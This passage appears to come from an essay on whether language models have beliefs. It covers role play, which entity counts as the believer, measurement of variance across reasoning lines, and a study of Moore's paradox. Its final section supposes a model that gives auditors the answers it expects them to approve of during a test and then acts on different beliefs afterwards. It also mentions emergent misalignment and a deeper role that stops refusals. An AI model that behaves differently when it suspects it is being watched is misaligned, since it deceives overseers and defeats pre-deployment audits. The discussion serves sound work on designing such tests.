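Ward and colleagues also distinguish traits that stay constant during a conversation from traits that mirror the model's earlier replies. Truthfulness stayed constant in some contexts and mirrored earlier replies in others. Consistent answers may therefore reflect a steady belief or a tendency to match earlier replies.

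### Belief as a state inside the network

If we define a model's beliefs by its answers to direct questions, then a model that denies something every time anyone asks must believe its denial, so the denial can't be a lie. Interpretationists can avoid this result when the model's other actions suggest a different belief, for instance if it insists that the switch works but always orders a new one.

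Representationalists also want to look inside the model. In the allergy example, they would look for an internal state that represents the allergy, forms when the user mentions it and later affects the menu. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. It surveys several theories of what makes a state a representation. Informational theories, for example, require the state to carry information about the thing represented. Structural theories require the relations among states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, and teleosemantic theories require the state to have the function of representing.

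Carrying information isn't enough for belief. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, though the snow knows nothing about it. This is a reason to require, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standards do, that a model use a representation for it to count as a belief.

Requiring beliefs to be internal representations helps explain how a model could lie, since the state that guides it can differ from its output. But the requirement also makes belief harder to establish. Two models could behave identically even if only one had beliefs, and a tester who can't examine the network's internals couldn't tell which one did.

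### Playing a role

Murray Shanahan's work on role play raises a different doubt, about whether a model's statements are its own. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) asks what it means to attribute consciousness to conversational agents if they only imitate human behaviour. The same question arises for belief. An actor who plays a doctor and says the patient has measles isn't giving a diagnosis. If a chatbot is playing a character in everything it says, then "the model believes it" at best describes what the character believes.

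The analogy with an actor is imperfect because an actor still has beliefs when not performing. A network has no obvious equivalent of not performing, so its characters may be the only things that have beliefs. If a character's beliefs predict what the model does, an interpretationist has no reason to dismiss them as pretence.

Some role play seems to leave other beliefs in place. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while the models' internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. These representations changed more broadly in models with emergent misalignment, a condition in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. In another example, the ordinary assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model that researchers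 had pushed more deeply into the character did not.

This suggests that a shallow role mainly changes what the model says, while a deeper character also changes what it relies on. Lampinen and colleagues found reversed truth readings, which Beckmann and Butlin interpret as evidence that a model's representation of truth can depend on the character. The probe readings alone can't confirm that interpretation.

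### Whether a text predictor has to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether an incoherent language model can be irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, or whether norms of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. Someone who believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if they aren't, but someone who only imagines it is not. When a network is trained only on text, the standard for its internal states is how well they help to predict that text. The network might represent the world in order to predict what people write, but a simpler, false representation would meet the standard better if it led to better predictions. On this argument, a model trained only to predict text has representations but no beliefs, so Hofweber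 and colleagues exempt such models from coherence requirements.

Models trained for truthfulness are different, because rewarding truthful answers gives their internal states the function of getting things right. Giving a model a camera could have a similar effect, and so could training it on texts that developers chose because they were true. Texts that happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because the argument depends on the function of the states.

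Current chatbots have had both kinds of training, which makes their failures hard to interpret. A chatbot that contradicts itself might be failing to aim at the truth, or it might be accurately reproducing what people write. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these explanations by training a model from scratch on text whose coherence the researchers control. In a companion study, Hase and colleagues found that such a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training text was, but its updates fell far short of Bayesian ones. Hofweber and colleagues regard the first finding as mostly supporting the view that rational norms influence the model. It seems weak evidence for that, since a model that only predicted text would also track the incoherence of its training text.

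Interpretationists can attribute beliefs to a network without settling what its states are for. They assume a fair amount of rationality whenever they attribute beliefs, so they treat mild incoherence as a mistake and extreme incoherence as evidence against there being any beliefs.

### The weights, the instance and the character

Contradictory answers are only a fault if they come from the same believer. Two people who disagree are not incoherent. Which answers a checker should compare therefore depends on whose beliefs they are supposed to be:

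| Believer | Answers that should fit together | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | All the model's answers, in any conversation | Behaviour varies widely with the context |
| The instance | All the answers in one conversation | The character can change partway through |
| A character in one conversation | The answers given while that character is speaking | A new character starts out with the old one's memories |
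| A character across conversations | That character's answers wherever it appears | No memory links the conversations |

Chalmers proposes that whatever we talk to should actually process our messages and produce the replies, persist through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires we attribute to it, and form a single system. The weights do badly on persistence and coherence because they are an abstract set of numbers that doesn't change during a conversation and supports very different behaviour in different conversations. The hardware also does badly, because one message may go to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once.

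The remaining candidate is the conversation itself. Chalmers favours a thread, a virtual entity that the conversation's memory holds together, even if a company switches the conversation to another model halfway. Beckmann and Butlin object that a switch replaces almost everything inside the thread. In one of their examples, Claude was asked for a line that rhymed with one about grabbing a carrot. A representation of the word "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, which ended with that word. If another model took over after the first two words, "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might end with "habit" instead.

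The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation, even without a switch. On this view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one next-token calculation to another, which is too little for a continuing mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each calculation also draws on stored activations from earlier positions. They count 64,000 such links, each carrying 128 numbers, in Llama 3 70B after only 100 tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions).

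Beckmann and Butlin's reply shows that the connections are rich, but not that they contain anything independent of the text. When the same model resumes a conversation on another server, it usually recalculates its activations from the transcript, with almost identical results. Birch could therefore say that the transcript and weights still determine everything. They can answer that a plan which guides the next ten words is a mental connection of sorts, even if the network can reconstruct it from the transcript.

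#### When the character changes

The case for attributing beliefs to characters depends on evidence that some characters are stable and recur. Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, had three models answer questions in 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 8 and 19 in the other two models. The main direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian, which resemble the ordinary assistant, to roles such as ghost and demon.

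In one conversation, a user gradually steered a model into describing itself as conscious, a character that Chalmers calls Aura. The model's activations drifted away from the assistant's end of the scale, and the Aura-like replies disappeared when researchers stopped the drift. Beckmann and Butlin then ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B. They kept the text of an Aura conversation the same but moved the stored activations for the model's own replies about 15% towards the assistant. They asked the model who it was ten times with each set of activations. It always called itself a ghost in the machine with the original set and a language model with the edited set. The same transcript can therefore lead to different answers if the stored activations differ, although ordinary users can't make such an edit.

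It is less clear whether Aura is a new believer or the same one with a new personality. Beckmann and Butlin compare the change to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people regard him as the same person before and after. Like Gage, Aura keeps its earlier memories. But Gage had one body throughout, and those who favour characters can argue that bodily continuity matters less for a language model.

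Treating a character as one believer across conversations has a stranger result. If one user credibly told Aura that an event had happened and another credibly told it the opposite, Aura would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin suggest seeing such a character as a believer with many branches, each with its own experiences, which is no odder than a person believing different things at different times. They don't choose between the instance and the two kinds of character as the believer, and there is still little evidence for sharp boundaries between characters. Shanahan may be right to suggest, in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), that even a chatbot's "I" can refer to different things in different contexts.

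The instance is usually the most practical choice for checking beliefs, because a tester can copy it exactly. If a conversation contains an obvious change of role, it makes sense to check the answers before and after the change separately as well as together. If each set is coherent but the combined set is not, the change of character is a likely explanation for the incoherence.

### One case, five lines of reasoning

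Smolin and Wilder measured how much of a model's belief belongs to the weights and how much to the instance. They had a model reason five times about each of 30 cases in each of three domains, for example about whether a player was the werewolf, without telling it to settle on a number. They then repeatedly asked copies that shared each line of reasoning the same probability question, collecting 25 answers per case.

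If the answers depended only on the weights and the case, it wouldn't matter which line of reasoning came first. In fact, answers that followed the same line were more alike. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between lines of reasoning and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance among answers that share a line. The share of the variation that the line explains is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

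It was typically about 0.5 in the two models tested, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. This is a share of the variation within a single case, so it doesn't show how large that variation was.

Smolin and Wilder also collected all 16 of their reports and decisions from each line. Reports from one line usually helped predict decisions from another, so instances with the same weights tended to have similar beliefs. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the reports and decisions came from the same line. Sampled reasoning therefore creates real differences between instances that start from the same evidence.

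This affects any comparison of answers from different conversations. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.10. If a tester asks for the credence in a statement in one conversation and in its negation in another, the sum will typically differ from 1 by about 0.20, even if each instance's average credences are coherent. If the two questions branch from the same reasoning, the typical difference falls to 0.14. Variation between instances could explain some of the incoherence that Filbry and colleagues found between conversations.

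Asking more questions in one conversation won't show what the model would say on average, because the answers all depend on the conclusion already reached there. With the same invented figures, the average of 25 answers from one line of reasoning would typically be off by 0.10, while the average of one answer from each of 25 separate lines would be off by about 0.03. A tester should therefore sample several continuations of an instance's own reasoning to learn what that instance accepts, and many fresh conversations to describe the trained model.

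### Moore's paradox

A tester who treats an answer as evidence of belief has to assume that the model is asserting it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that assertion and belief are closely connected. The sentence "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since a gate can be closed without anyone knowing. But it is absurd to assert, because someone who asserts that the gate is closed implies that they believe it.

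In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise this absurdity. They gave 12 models sentences by a speaker called Robin and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Eleven were open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Each was tested with and without reasoning. Each of 200 statements had a Moorean version, an ordinary version ending "but that's okay" and a contradictory version ending "but it isn't". Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the Moorean ones less and the contradictions least, as people do. The only exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning.

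The models were responding to more than a familiar string of words. Rewording the Moorean sentences generally didn't make them more acceptable to the models. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. It should rise, because reading aloud doesn't commit Robin to believing what is on the page. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose much less, by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

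A harder question is whether the models worked this out from what Robin would have to believe. If they did, their judgements as listeners should follow from their judgements about speakers:

$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

Here $S(u \mid s)$ is how likely a speaker in situation $s$ is to say the sentence $u$, $P(s)$ is how likely $s$ was beforehand, and $L(s \mid u)$ is how likely a listener should consider $s$ after hearing $u$. A listener should rule out any situation in which the speaker would never say $u$.

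Zheng and colleagues collected both sets of ratings from each model for 12 situations. In one, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Most models predicted that Robin would say it wasn't safe, following belief over evidence, and ruled out "it is safe, but I don't believe that". Given that sentence, however, they rated this situation as plausible for the speaker. With reasoning, each family's listeners accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that its speakers had ruled out, compared with 2% to 34% without reasoning.

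The models may have reached the right verdicts another way, by recognizing Moore's paradox. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a rule speakers must follow. Written reasoning doesn't always accurately show how a model reached its answer, but the mismatch in the ratings supports the same conclusion.

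The study concerns Robin's assertions, so it doesn't test whether the models believe their own. It does remove one reason to assume they do. A model can know that people should assert only what they believe without applying that rule to its own replies.

A tester could try a first-person version by asking in one copy of a conversation whether the gate is closed, and in another whether the model believes that it is. But a chatbot might answer yes to the first question and respond to the second by denying that it has any beliefs. Taken literally, the two replies make a Moorean sentence, "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that it is." The denial may express a general view about AI, though, rather than a view about the gate. The tester would avoid that problem by asking whether the model would lock up for the night without checking the gate.

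### Answers given under suspicion

A model may also answer differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a model often considered that it might be under evaluation. The model may still have answered honestly, but testers can't assume it would give the same answers in ordinary use.

UK AISI's earlier report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines audits before deployment, among other kinds of oversight. If a model that suspects it is being tested gives the answers it expects an auditor to approve of, its reports may be more coherent than its beliefs. It could report coherent credences throughout the test and act on different ones afterwards. A bundle check would not detect this, because it tests only the credences the model reports.

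Comparing a model's reports to two audiences can reveal insincerity only if the model's suspicion that it is being tested differs between them. Suppose a model's confidence in a statement is 0.80, but it reports 0.50 whenever it suspects a test. If the tester plays both an auditor and an ordinary customer, and the model suspects a test in both cases, it will report 0.50 both times, and the tester may wrongly conclude that 0.50 is sincere.

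Better evidence would come from decisions in real use, where the belief matters to the task and nobody has asked about it. Suppose a model tells an auditor that it doubts a sensor, but relies on that sensor throughout a week of repairs. Its statement and its actions are conflicting evidence of what it accepts. The actions are harder to interpret than a stated probability, because the model may have had other reasons to use the sensor, but they are less likely to be a performance for the auditor.
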